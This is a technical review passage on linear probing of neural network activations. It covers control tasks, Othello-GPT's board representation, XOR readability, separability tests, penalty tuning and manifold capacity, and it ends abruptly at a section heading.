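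Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. It reads out tags by prompting the language model instead of fitting a classifier to its activations. This method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual reasoning, such a small gap means the method is unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations encode which word is present, and the control task depends on that information. A high control score can therefore come from a representation that makes word identity easy to read, or from a powerful probe.

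*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different remedy, which is to measure how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects both how hard the rule is to learn and the probe's final accuracy. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits even if the final accuracy is high. The measure worked with the default nonlinear probe that had shown low selectivity, without the tuning that selectivity requires.

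The uncertainty about word identity also matters for more recent models. Li and Subramani (2025, *Model Internal Sleuthing*) probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They predicted each word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, or dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*). Their linear probe used ridge regression, which fits the labels by penalised least squares instead of logistic loss. Their nonlinear probe had 64 hidden units. The control task gave each word form a random class.

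Linear probes' accuracy on English inflection stayed near 90–100% at every layer, with selectivity of about 40 to 60 percentage points. Their accuracy on English lexemes started at 80–100% and fell with depth, but selectivity was close to zero at every layer. Li and Subramani conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. Another reading is that the real lexeme task and its control are too alike. A word's spelling nearly determines its lexeme, so both tasks mostly require recognising the word and looking up an answer. We would then expect low selectivity even if the network represented word identity well.

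Linear probes were also more selective on average than nonlinear ones for both properties. On lexemes, the nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate but less selective, so at least part of their advantage in accuracy probably came from memorisation.

Researchers still use control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents as a standard baseline, but their design has become more specific to the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another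 shuffles the real labels within each position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of about 0.28 on a LLaMA model and 0.26 on a slightly smaller Qwen model.

The contrast is larger in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes for whether a sequence had an odd or even count reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on labels taken from other sequences stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Results like these rule out memorisation much more convincingly than a perfect fit to the training set does.

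### Othello boards with two sets of labels

A control task can show that a probe's success means little. A probe's failure can also be misleading if the researcher chose labels that do not match how the network stores the information.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue games written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

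Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's 512-dimensional activations. For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicted whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, hardly better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but only on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

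Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The table shows the lowest held-out error at any layer. The two papers' figures for black and white differ somewhat, but changing the labels makes a far larger difference.

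| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

The black-and-white labels are an XOR because a disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. Suppose the network represents "mine" along a direction u and "yours" along −u. Then u points towards black discs when black is to move and towards white discs when white is to move. These cases cancel in a probe fitted to all the moves, so its best weight along u is close to zero. Nanda calls this a pathological case for linear probes in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A black-and-white probe that Nanda fitted to only one player's moves was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably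 well on the other player's moves with its output reversed.

The size of the error fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about a quarter of the time, close to the error rate both papers report for linear probes. A different loss or a weaker penalty would not have helped. The nonlinear probes probably succeeded by reading two linear features, the owner of the disc and the player to move, and computing their XOR.

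The 0.4% is probably not due to memorisation. In 512 dimensions, half of all labellings of 1,026 points are separable, whereas Nanda and colleagues drew their training data from 3.5 million games and tested on 1,000 others. They also checked whether the network uses the probe's directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they added the probe's direction to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, developed for their nonlinear probes, gave a similar average of 0.12.

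*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found that linear probes can read "mine" and "yours" even in a single-layer Othello network.

The first paper's linear probes did fail, and its nonlinear probes had found something real. But these results did not show that the representation itself was nonlinear, because linearity depends on the labels as well as the activations. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", and give an example from physics. If a network stores the square of the distance between two objects, it represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents the squared distance, which the law of gravity uses, linearly.

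### XORs of unrelated features

Othello-GPT evidently had no direction for the colour of a disc that worked for both players. Experiments by Sam Marks, who had studied true and false statements with Tegmark, nevertheless supported Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often represent XORs linearly. Marks had run them to refute the suggestion. He expected, as one might from the Othello result, that a network would have no direction for most XORs unless it had some reason to compute them.

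Marks took statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Every statement then had three binary features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks fitted logistic probes to the layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. The probes could read each feature. They could also read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" with nearly perfect held-out accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it. In another test, Marks ended passages of random text with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and again found a probe that could read the XOR of these two choices.

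Cover's count helps to explain how this is possible. If "Alice" and "not" each shift the activation by a fixed amount, the four combinations form a parallelogram, and no plane separates the XOR labelling. But four points that do not lie in a common plane are separable under every labelling. If "not" slightly changes how the model represents "Alice", the fourth group of activations moves out of the plane of the other three, and a linear probe can read the XOR as long as the scatter within each group is small. A commenter on the experiments proposed this kind of interference as an explanation, which would mean that the model need not compute the XOR for any purpose.

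The training set held 2,400 statements, 80% of the 3,000 available, and the activations had 5,120 dimensions. Because there were fewer statements than dimensions, Cover's theorem guarantees that every labelling of the training statements is linearly separable, provided their activations are in general position. Only accuracy on the 600 held-out statements is therefore evidence that the activations encode the labels.

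A large network might still make many XORs readable on new examples by chance, as in the random layers that Xu and colleagues studied. Marks therefore shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and repeated the experiment. Probes could still detect the words "Alice" and "not" separately, but they could not read the XOR of the two. A probe that computes OR instead of XOR would score 75%, because it is wrong only when both words are present, and the XOR probe did no better. Fabien Roger tested small networks with random weights and found that XORs became readable only when the input contained many redundant copies of each feature. Transformers often have such redundancy, though perhaps not enough to explain Marks's results.

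Some of the shuffled network's probes also scored well below the 50% that guessing would give on held-out statements. Commenters pointed out that this should not happen with independent training and test sets, and Marks agreed that the two were not independent. The full dataset is balanced, so if the training set contains too many true statements about India, the test set contains too few. A probe that learns to associate "India" with truth will then do worse than chance. Each statement also has a negated twin with the same speaker and the opposite truth value, so a probe that memorises a city from one twin will tend to misclassify the other.

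This flaw probably does not account for the main finding. Twins also have opposite labels for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", so both kinds of dependence would lower the XOR probe's score. Marks later repeated the random-text test with 10,000 inputs to check that the scores far below 50% would go away. Even that sample is small by Cover's standard, since about 99% of labellings of 10,000 points in 5,120 dimensions are separable.

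An attempted replication is harder to reconcile with the original result. Using a different language model, a commenter trained probes on 100,000 product reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. The probes read the speaker and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but read the XOR with at most 75%, no better than the "or" baseline. These results are preliminary and come from a different model, so they do not refute Marks, but they suggest that probes cannot always read XORs.

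If XORs are common, they can make a probe fail on data unlike its training set. If a truth probe is trained only on statements without "not", "true" and "true XOR not" have identical labels, so the fitted direction may contain some of each. On statements with "not", the two labels are opposite, and the XOR part pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. Consistent with this, Marks found that a truth probe transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements but less well from plain statements to negated ones. The XOR part does less harm if activations vary less along XOR directions than along the directions of the original features, as they did in Marks's data.

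### Testing separability directly

A researcher who wants to know whether a given training set is separable does not need a probe. It is enough to ask whether any w and b satisfy

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

These are the constraints of the hard-margin SVM without the requirement to minimise ‖w‖². Using a threshold of 1 instead of 0 does not change which labellings are separable, because multiplying w and b by a large enough number raises every positive score above 1. The constraints are linear in w and b, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably.

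Solving the hard-margin problem gives a proof of whether the two classes are linearly separable. If a solution exists, it is a separating plane, which can be verified by checking that every point's score has the correct sign. If none exists, some weighted average of the positive points equals a weighted average of the negative points. A separating plane would need to have that shared point strictly on both sides, which is impossible. For the XOR labelling of a square's corners, weights of ½ put both averages at the centre. Training errors from a logistic probe do not prove that the classes are inseparable.

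Running the same programme on shuffled labels shows whether a positive answer means anything. If the shuffled labels are separable too, it does not.

A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish classes that overlap a little from classes that overlap completely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, define a graded measure called D-LSM. It keeps every example of a target class A on one side of a plane and counts how many examples of the other class B are unavoidably on that side too:

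s(A, B) = 1 − (smallest possible number of such intrusions) / (number of points in A)

The value is 1 exactly when the classes are separable, and it can be negative if the intruders outnumber the target class. For example, suppose a line has one red point at 0 and blue points at −1 and 1. With red as the target, any half-line that contains 0 also contains at least one blue point, so s = 1 − 1/1 = 0. With blue as the target, any half-line that contains both blue points also contains the red one, so s = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The measure is "directional" because exchanging the classes can change it.

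D-LSM does not change under an injective affine map, which is any combination of shifts, rotations and stretches that keeps distinct points distinct. This is because every plane in the old coordinates has a counterpart in the new ones with the same points on each side. Standardising the activations can change the hard-margin direction and the margin, but not D-LSM. A network layer that only applies such a map cannot improve D-LSM either, so any gain has to come from the nonlinear step that follows.

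Wei and colleagues derived conditions under which common nonlinear steps are certain to improve linear separability. They started from point sets with a D-LSM of 0.6 and tried 18,360 combinations of data, shift, scale and activation function. In 5,841 of them, the conditions guaranteed an improvement that a test for complete separability would have missed, because the classes were still not separable afterwards.

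The exact value is hard to find for large datasets, so for trained networks they search over many planes and report the value for the best one found. This estimate can be too low but never too high. An estimate of 1 therefore proves that the points are separable, but an estimate of 0.98 may mean either that they overlap or that the search missed a better plane. The linear programme can determine which is the case.

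The plane has to keep every target example on the same side, so one mislabelled target deep inside the other class can lower D-LSM sharply, while it would add only one error to an ordinary probe's total. D-LSM also equals 1 for every labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect value, like a perfect hard-margin fit, needs to be compared with results on shuffled labels.

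## Penalty and loss function compared on concept datasets

On real language model activations, the strength of the penalty can matter far more than the choice between logistic and hinge loss. *RAPTOR* tuned the L2 penalty of a logistic probe and gained about 3.5 points of held-out accuracy on average over a fixed penalty. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) replaced the logistic loss with the hinge loss and got almost the same direction. Much of this contrast arises because the first comparison used thousands of dimensions, often with no more than a few examples per dimension, while the second used 64 dimensions with up to 50 examples per dimension.

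### A tuned penalty and a fixed one

*RAPTOR* proposes a logistic probe with an L2 penalty tuned separately for each model, layer and concept. The researchers tested it on six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on six datasets with yes-or-no labels. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and another fifth for validation. At each layer, they standardised the last token's activations and fitted the probe on the remaining examples, once for each of 100 penalty strengths spread over a millionfold range. They kept the strength with the highest validation accuracy and used it to refit the probe on the training and validation examples.

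The comparisons included a logistic probe with the same penalty everywhere and a mean-difference readout with its boundary at the midpoint. The table gives held-out accuracy averaged over all layers, all six models and five random splits.

| Dataset | Label | Tuned penalty | Fixed penalty | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | true or false statement about a city | 92.3% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
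| STSA | positive or negative film review | 90.6% | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Sarcasm | sarcastic or sincere headline | 88.5% | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| CounterFact | true or false factual statement | 75.4% | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| HateXplain | hateful or harmless post | 73.7% | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Common | true or false everyday claim | 70.6% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

Tuning the penalty gained 3.52 points on this measure, and 3.08 points when each method used the single layer that did best in validation. It made little difference on easy concepts such as Cities, where the fixed penalty scored 99.4% at the best layer and the tuned one 99.3%. The gains were largest on hard concepts such as HateXplain, where the average over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B was 67.6% with the fixed penalty and 75.0% with the tuned one.

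Gaps of this size can reverse comparisons between models and between methods. With the fixed penalty, hateful posts seem easier to detect in the activations of Qwen2.5-3B (68.7%) than in those of the larger Qwen2.5-32B (66.3%). With the tuned penalty, the larger model scores higher, at 74.0% compared with 70.9%. On Common, the mean difference scores higher than the logistic probe with a fixed penalty but lower than the one with a tuned penalty.

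Part of the mean-difference method's deficit may come from preprocessing. The researchers standardised the activations for the logistic probes but computed the mean-difference figures from raw activations, and rescaling the coordinates changes the mean-difference boundary.

### Refitting after dropping a fifth of the data

A researcher who wants to interpret a direction, or add it to a model's activations, needs it to depend on the concept and not on the particular examples. *RAPTOR* tests this for three of the models. The researchers dropped a random 20% of the examples available for fitting, refitted the readout on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between each pair of the 20 directions. A value of 1 means all 20 directions were the same, apart from sign, while two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a value of about 0.01.

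| Readout | Mean accuracy over layers | Typical cosine between refits | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 81.9% | 0.90 | 26° |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 0.81 | 36° |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 78.5% | 0.95 | 18° |
| Mean difference | 74.7% | 0.99 | 8° |

The accuracies cover all six models, and the cosines are medians over the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets. Gaussian Concept Subspace is an earlier method that models a range of directions for each concept instead of a single direction.

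The mean difference was the steadiest readout but the least accurate. Every example has the same weight in a class average, so removing a fifth of several thousand examples barely changes it. A weakly penalised logistic probe is less steady because it depends mostly on the smaller number of examples that are hardest to classify. Steadiness alone doesn't make a readout good, since a direction chosen without using the data would have the maximum steadiness score of 1.

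The fixed-penalty probe was less accurate and less steady than the tuned one, which suggests its penalty was usually too weak. A stronger penalty would have moved it towards the mean difference and made it steadier.

The cosines probably overstate how well the directions would agree on fresh data. Any two of the reduced datasets share about four fifths of their examples, so they also share most of their accidental features.

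A steadier direction is also not always better for changing a model's output. The researchers added directions for positive or negative sentiment to a model's activations while it wrote film reviews, and had another language model rate the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.74 without intervention, 2.14 with the steadier Gaussian Concept Subspace direction and 2.88 with the tuned logistic direction. Both effects are modest, and the test did not include the mean difference.

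### How many examples the separability test used

The nearly hard-margin SVM in *RAPTOR* separated 152 of 168 cases. Whether this is surprising depends on the number of examples and dimensions, but the paper's table of results does not list the model or the size of the training sets.

The test covers 28 layers per dataset, and among the six models of the main benchmark, only Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B have 28 layers. Their activations contain 3,072 and 3,584 numbers, respectively. The sizes of some datasets can be inferred from the benchmark accuracies. On Common, the logistic probes' average accuracies over five splits all fit multiples of 1/6,000, which implies 1,200 test texts per split and leaves 4,800 for training and validation. The same arithmetic leaves about 3,200 texts for training and validation on CounterFact and 1,200 on Cities.

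Cover's counting theorem implies that half of all labellings of 6,146 points in 3,072 dimensions are linearly separable, as are practically all labellings of 4,800 points. If the test used no more texts than the benchmark, the SVM would therefore have separated random labels on these three datasets too, so its 72 successes there are almost no evidence about the concepts.

The 12 failures on the same datasets are harder to explain. Either the solver stopped too early, as its convergence warnings suggest for some runs, or the activations were not in general position. The second explanation is plausible for the earliest layers, because many of the texts end in a full stop, and its activation in those layers contains little information about the rest of the sentence. A perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, separated only 144 of the 168 cases within 2,000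 passes, but it may have needed more passes.

### Hinge and logistic loss on rhetorical questions

Yao and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes rhetorical questions from requests for information. They used a Twitter dataset with 3,200 training and 1,000 test examples, and a Reddit dataset with 384 training and 484 test examples. In their main experiments, they took the last token's activation in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and reduced it to 64 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted a logistic probe, a linear SVM with hinge loss and a mean-difference direction.

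They compared the three readouts by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a readout scores a randomly chosen rhetorical question higher than a randomly chosen informational one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the offset b and the length of w do not affect it.

Both trained probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. The mean difference reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers, so it was clearly behind on Twitter but close on Reddit. The directions compare as follows:

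| | Cosine | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge and logistic, both datasets | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Mean difference and trained probes, Twitter | mostly below 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Mean difference and trained probes, Reddit | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |

Yao and colleagues also compared the 20% of test questions that each readout ranked as most rhetorical. For the mean difference and a trained probe, about a quarter of the questions that appeared on either list appeared on both. On Reddit, each list has 97 questions, so the two shared about 39, whereas two random lists would share about 19. The lists of the least rhetorical questions overlapped more, with about two thirds of each list also appearing on the other.

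Two readouts with similar AUROC could thus select quite different examples as the clearest of a concept. Yao and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that the models represent several kinds of rhetorical question along different directions. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since 384 examples determine 64 weights only roughly. Refitting on reduced datasets would show how much of it is noise.

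The choice of training data mattered much more than the loss function. Directions fitted on Twitter and on Reddit had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4, although each reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset. When Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit questions using mean-difference directions in Qwen3-32B, the top 1% averaged 189 tokens with the direction fitted on Reddit and 126 with the one fitted on Twitter. The Reddit direction seems to give higher scores to questions within long arguments, and the Twitter direction to short retorts.

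Two readouts can behave similarly even when their cosine is low. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second, which is independent of it, has a variance of 1. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.45, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the second coordinate varies much less than the first. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which accounts for such differences in variance. For the rhetorical questions, the rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 confirm that the mean difference did order the examples differently.

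### Why the two results are compatible

In 64 dimensions, random labellings of more than a few hundred points are almost never separable. The Twitter classes are almost certainly not separable either. If a plane separated all 3,200 training examples, the maximum-margin plane would normally have at most 65 support vectors, and Cortes and Vapnik's bound would cap its error rate at about 2%. An AUROC of 0.9 usually corresponds to an error rate closer to 18%. The hinge probe was therefore a soft-margin SVM fitted to overlapping classes, for which no hard-margin SVM exists.

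The hinge and logistic losses should give similar directions when the classes overlap and there are many examples per dimension. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance but different means. Among all directions that keep the average scores of the two classes a given distance apart, any convex loss favours the one along which scores vary least within each class, because extra variation around the same average can only raise the expected loss. Both losses are convex, so they lead to the same direction given enough data. The mean difference ignores the covariance, so it generally gives a different direction.

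The PCA step put the experiment in this regime. Qwen3-32B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so without the projection every labelling of the 3,200 Twitter examples would be separable, provided the examples are in general position. Yao and colleagues checked that the projection changed the mean difference's AUROC by less than one percentage point, but this does not show that it had as little effect on the trained probes. The low-variance directions that PCA removes can still separate the classes, and a trained probe can give them large weights. The finding that the two losses are nearly identical therefore applies only to the 64-dimensional projection.

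*A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives when training data are linearly separable. It assumes normally distributed, independent features and lets the number of features p and the number of examples n grow in a fixed ratio. The data are then separable when p/n is above a threshold between 0 and ½, and not separable when it is below. Random labels would put the threshold at ½, which matches Cover's result of two examples per dimension. More informative labels lower the threshold, so the data remain separable with more examples per feature.

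Soudry and colleagues proved that, above the threshold, an unpenalised logistic probe converges to the hard-margin SVM if it is trained for long enough. In high dimensions, the difference between the two therefore comes from the penalty or from stopping training early.

Neither *RAPTOR* nor Yao and colleagues measured how well an exact hard-margin SVM predicts new examples across their models and datasets. *RAPTOR* used nearly hard-margin SVMs only to check for training errors. The two studies therefore don't directly estimate how much more or less accurate a hard-margin SVM would be than a well-tuned logistic probe.

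*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026) compares a logistic probe with a linear SVM on 37 photographs of emeralds in three clarity grades, using 768-dimensional activations from each of four image networks. The logistic probe's AUROC, averaged over the grades, ranged from 0.625 to 0.768. The SVM ranked the networks in the same order but scored 0.03 to 0.10 lower on each. The gap cannot be attributed to the loss function, because there were so few photographs and the paper does not state the penalty for either classifier.

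### Errors near the threshold

Deng and colleagues also calculated how the error on new examples changes as a classifier uses more features. In their main example, the error falls, rises as p/n approaches the threshold, and falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. At the threshold, a plane can only just fit every training label, including the misleading ones, which leaves no room to choose a better direction. With more features, many planes fit, and the one with the widest margin can classify new examples well. The lowest error in the example is in the separable region, so fitting the training data perfectly isn't necessarily harmful.

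The gains from tuning in *RAPTOR* show a similar pattern when the models are sorted by the size of their activations:

| Model | Dimensions | Gain on Common | Gain on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

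Common has 4,800 texts, or 2.3 per dimension in the smallest model and 0.6 in the largest. The smallest model is closest to the threshold, and tuning helps it most. The published HateXplain dataset contains about 20,000 posts. If the researchers used all of them, they had about 8 per dimension in the smallest model, 3 in Qwen2.5-32B and 2 in the largest. The gain from tuning peaks between the smallest and largest models. Closeness to the threshold would also explain why the fixed penalty made Qwen2.5-32B look worse than Qwen2.5-3B. The six models differ in many other ways, though, so they can only suggest this explanation.

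RAPTOR's own theoretical analysis adds the penalty to a similar model. It splits the fitted weight vector into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length r at right angles to it, which comes from chance features of the training set. The penalty changes the ratio a/r, and this ratio determines both the accuracy and the steadiness of the probe. Two probes fitted to independent samples have a cosine of about

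a² / (a² + r²)

Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the true direction predicts only 78% of them. The formulas then give:

| Angle between probe and true direction | Accuracy on new examples | Cosine between two independent probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 78% | 1 |
| 30° | 73% | 0.75 |
| 45° | 68% | 0.5 |

The 5-point gap between 30° and 45° is close to the 5.5 points that tuning gained on HateXplain. The formulas assume a normal distribution, which real activations do not follow. The researchers still used a related formula to predict how accuracy changes with the number of examples, and the median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90 over 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. This median is somewhat inflated because they reported the best-fitting penalty for each combination.

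### What mislabelled examples do

Label noise can turn a weakly penalised probe away from the true direction, as a small example with ten training activations, five from each class, shows. All ten share one coordinate, which is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Each activation also has a private coordinate of size 2, which is zero for the other nine. Only the shared coordinate helps with new examples. The private coordinates resemble the accidental parts of real activations, which are nearly at right angles to one another in thousands of dimensions.

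If all the labels are correct, the hard-margin SVM and the mean difference have exactly the same direction, 32° from the shared coordinate. This tilt comes from the private coordinates, which happen to match the labels in the training set.

If one label in each class is wrong, the hard-margin SVM must also fit those two labels, which it can do only through the two examples' private coordinates. It gives these coordinates weights of 5/7, compared with 2/7 for those of the correctly labelled examples, and the weight on the shared coordinate drops from 5/7 to 3/7. Its direction is then 72° from the shared coordinate. The mean difference gives all ten private coordinates equal weight, and its direction turns only to 47°.

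A logistic probe moves from the second direction towards the first as its penalty weakens, so a strong penalty is better here. A very strong penalty has a drawback on real activations, where coordinates differ in how much they vary and many vary together. A trained probe can correct for this, but the mean difference does not. The aim of tuning is to find a penalty weak enough to allow that correction but strong enough to limit the influence of wrong labels. Annotators often disagree about what counts as hateful, so it makes sense that tuning helped much more on HateXplain than on statements about which country a city is in.

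## Reasoning traces read by two classifiers and a capacity measure

Once a classifier is nearly always right, its accuracy can't show further changes in how well the classes are separated. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Polo, Chun and Chung, 2026) therefore compares two classifiers, a hard-margin SVM and a logistic probe, with a geometric measure called manifold capacity. The paper applies all three to a language model's activations as the model solves logic problems step by step. Both classifiers could still read an intermediate answer well after the model had moved on to later steps, but capacity soon fell almost to the level expected for random labels.

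Polo and colleagues conclude that high accuracy shows a model has retained some information, and that high capacity shows the information is ready for use. But we would expect the same measurements if a single signal simply became weaker.

### Boolean trees and loan applicants

The main task is to work out whether an expression such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)) is true. Each "and", "or" or "xor" is a node in a tree, and its two inputs are either constants or the answers of two lower nodes, called its children. A tree of height 5 has 31 nodes. Polo and colleagues generated 256 such expressions, half of them true.

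They gave the expressions to Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. It got 99% of the final answers right when it wrote out its steps, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing would give 50%.

The prompt numbered the nodes and told the model to solve them in order, writing three lines for each. The header line gives the node's number, the logic line gives the operation and its input values, and the result line gives the answer. Because responses differ in length, the same token position can fall in different parts of the solution. Polo and colleagues therefore took activations at the last token of the fixed text in each line, such as the colon after "Result". At each of these tokens and each layer, they had 256 activations, one per expression, which they could label with the correct value of any node in the tree.

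These tokens all come just before the model writes the node's answer, so a readout cannot succeed by detecting an answer already in the text. But the next word after "Result:" is "True" or "False", and the model produces it by applying a linear readout to the last layer's activation. If the model answers correctly, the two classes must be linearly separable in that layer, whatever role the written steps played. A rise in separability is more informative at earlier tokens, in middle layers, or when a later step depends on the answer.

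Polo and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eligibility task. The model reads a short profile of an applicant and checks age, income, credit score and savings against thresholds. It combines the four results into two group results, and those into a final decision. In one version the model follows a fixed template, and in another it writes ordinary sentences, each beginning with the name of an item.

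| Task | Model | Every step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 98% | 99% |
| Boolean | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95% | 97% |
| Boolean | gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 78% |
| Eligibility, template | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility, free text | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 77% | 83% |
| Eligibility, free text | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 65% |

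The labels are the correct values, not the values the model arrived at. In the less accurate runs, some labels therefore contradict the model's own working, which should lower both classifier accuracy and capacity.

### How to compute capacity

For a given node, token and layer, each activation has the label +1 for True or −1 for False. A plane through the origin separates the two answers if all 256 activations, each multiplied by its label, lie on the same side of it.

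All the weighted sums of the signed points, with non-negative weights, form a cone with its tip at the origin. With two signed points, the cone is the wedge between the rays from the origin through each point. If the signed points all lie in roughly the same direction, the cone is narrow and many planes separate the classes. As the points spread out in more directions, the cone widens and fewer planes separate the classes.

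To measure the width, draw a random vector t whose 4,096 coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. Find the point of the cone nearest to t, written Π(t), and take its squared distance from the origin. The average over many draws is

N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖²

and Polo and colleagues define the capacity as 2/N*, where 2 is the number of classes. Finding each nearest point is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) notes.

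The simplest cone is a single ray, which results when all the signed points have the same direction. Half of the random vectors point away from the ray, so the nearest point on it is the tip and they contribute zero. For the others, the nearest point's distance from the tip equals t's coordinate along the ray. The square of a standard normal coordinate averages 1, and only half of the vectors contribute, so N* is 0.5 and the capacity is 4.

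Two perpendicular signed points span a quarter of a plane. Each of the two coordinates contributes 0.5, so N* is 1 and the capacity is 2. More generally, two signed points at an angle of θ degrees give N* = 0.5 + θ/180.

For 256 randomly labelled points in general position, N* averages 128. A signed point is active if it has a positive weight in the sum that gives Π(t). For any t and any subset of the points, exactly one of the 2²⁵⁶ labellings makes that subset the active one. If every labelling is equally likely, so is every subset, and on average half of the points are active. Each active point adds one dimension to the face of the cone on which Π(t) lies, and each dimension adds 1 to the average squared length. The average is therefore 128, and the baseline capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016.

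This agrees with Cover's result that hyperplanes through the origin can separate exactly half of all labellings of 256 points in 128 dimensions. *Intrinsic Volumes of Polyhedral Cones* (2015) derives both results from a more general theory of how hyperplanes divide a space.

### Why N* counts random dimensions

Suppose a researcher projects the activations onto n randomly chosen dimensions and discards the other 4,096 − n. The classes stop being separable if the projection maps some weighted sum of the signed points to zero, where the weights are non-negative and not all zero. If the classes were separable before the projection, this happens when the discarded subspace contains a ray of the cone.

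Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, worked out how likely this is. They call the average squared length of Π(t) the statistical dimension of the cone, because for an ordinary subspace it equals the number of dimensions. They proved that a cone and a randomly oriented subspace are likely to share a ray if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space, and unlikely to if the sum is smaller. Here the condition for sharing a ray is

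N* + (4,096 − n) > 4,096

which simplifies to n < N*. The classes therefore usually stay separable in more than N* random dimensions and usually become inseparable in fewer. The theorem allows for a gradual change around the threshold, so N* is approximately the number of dimensions at which the chance is 50%.

### Capacity and margin

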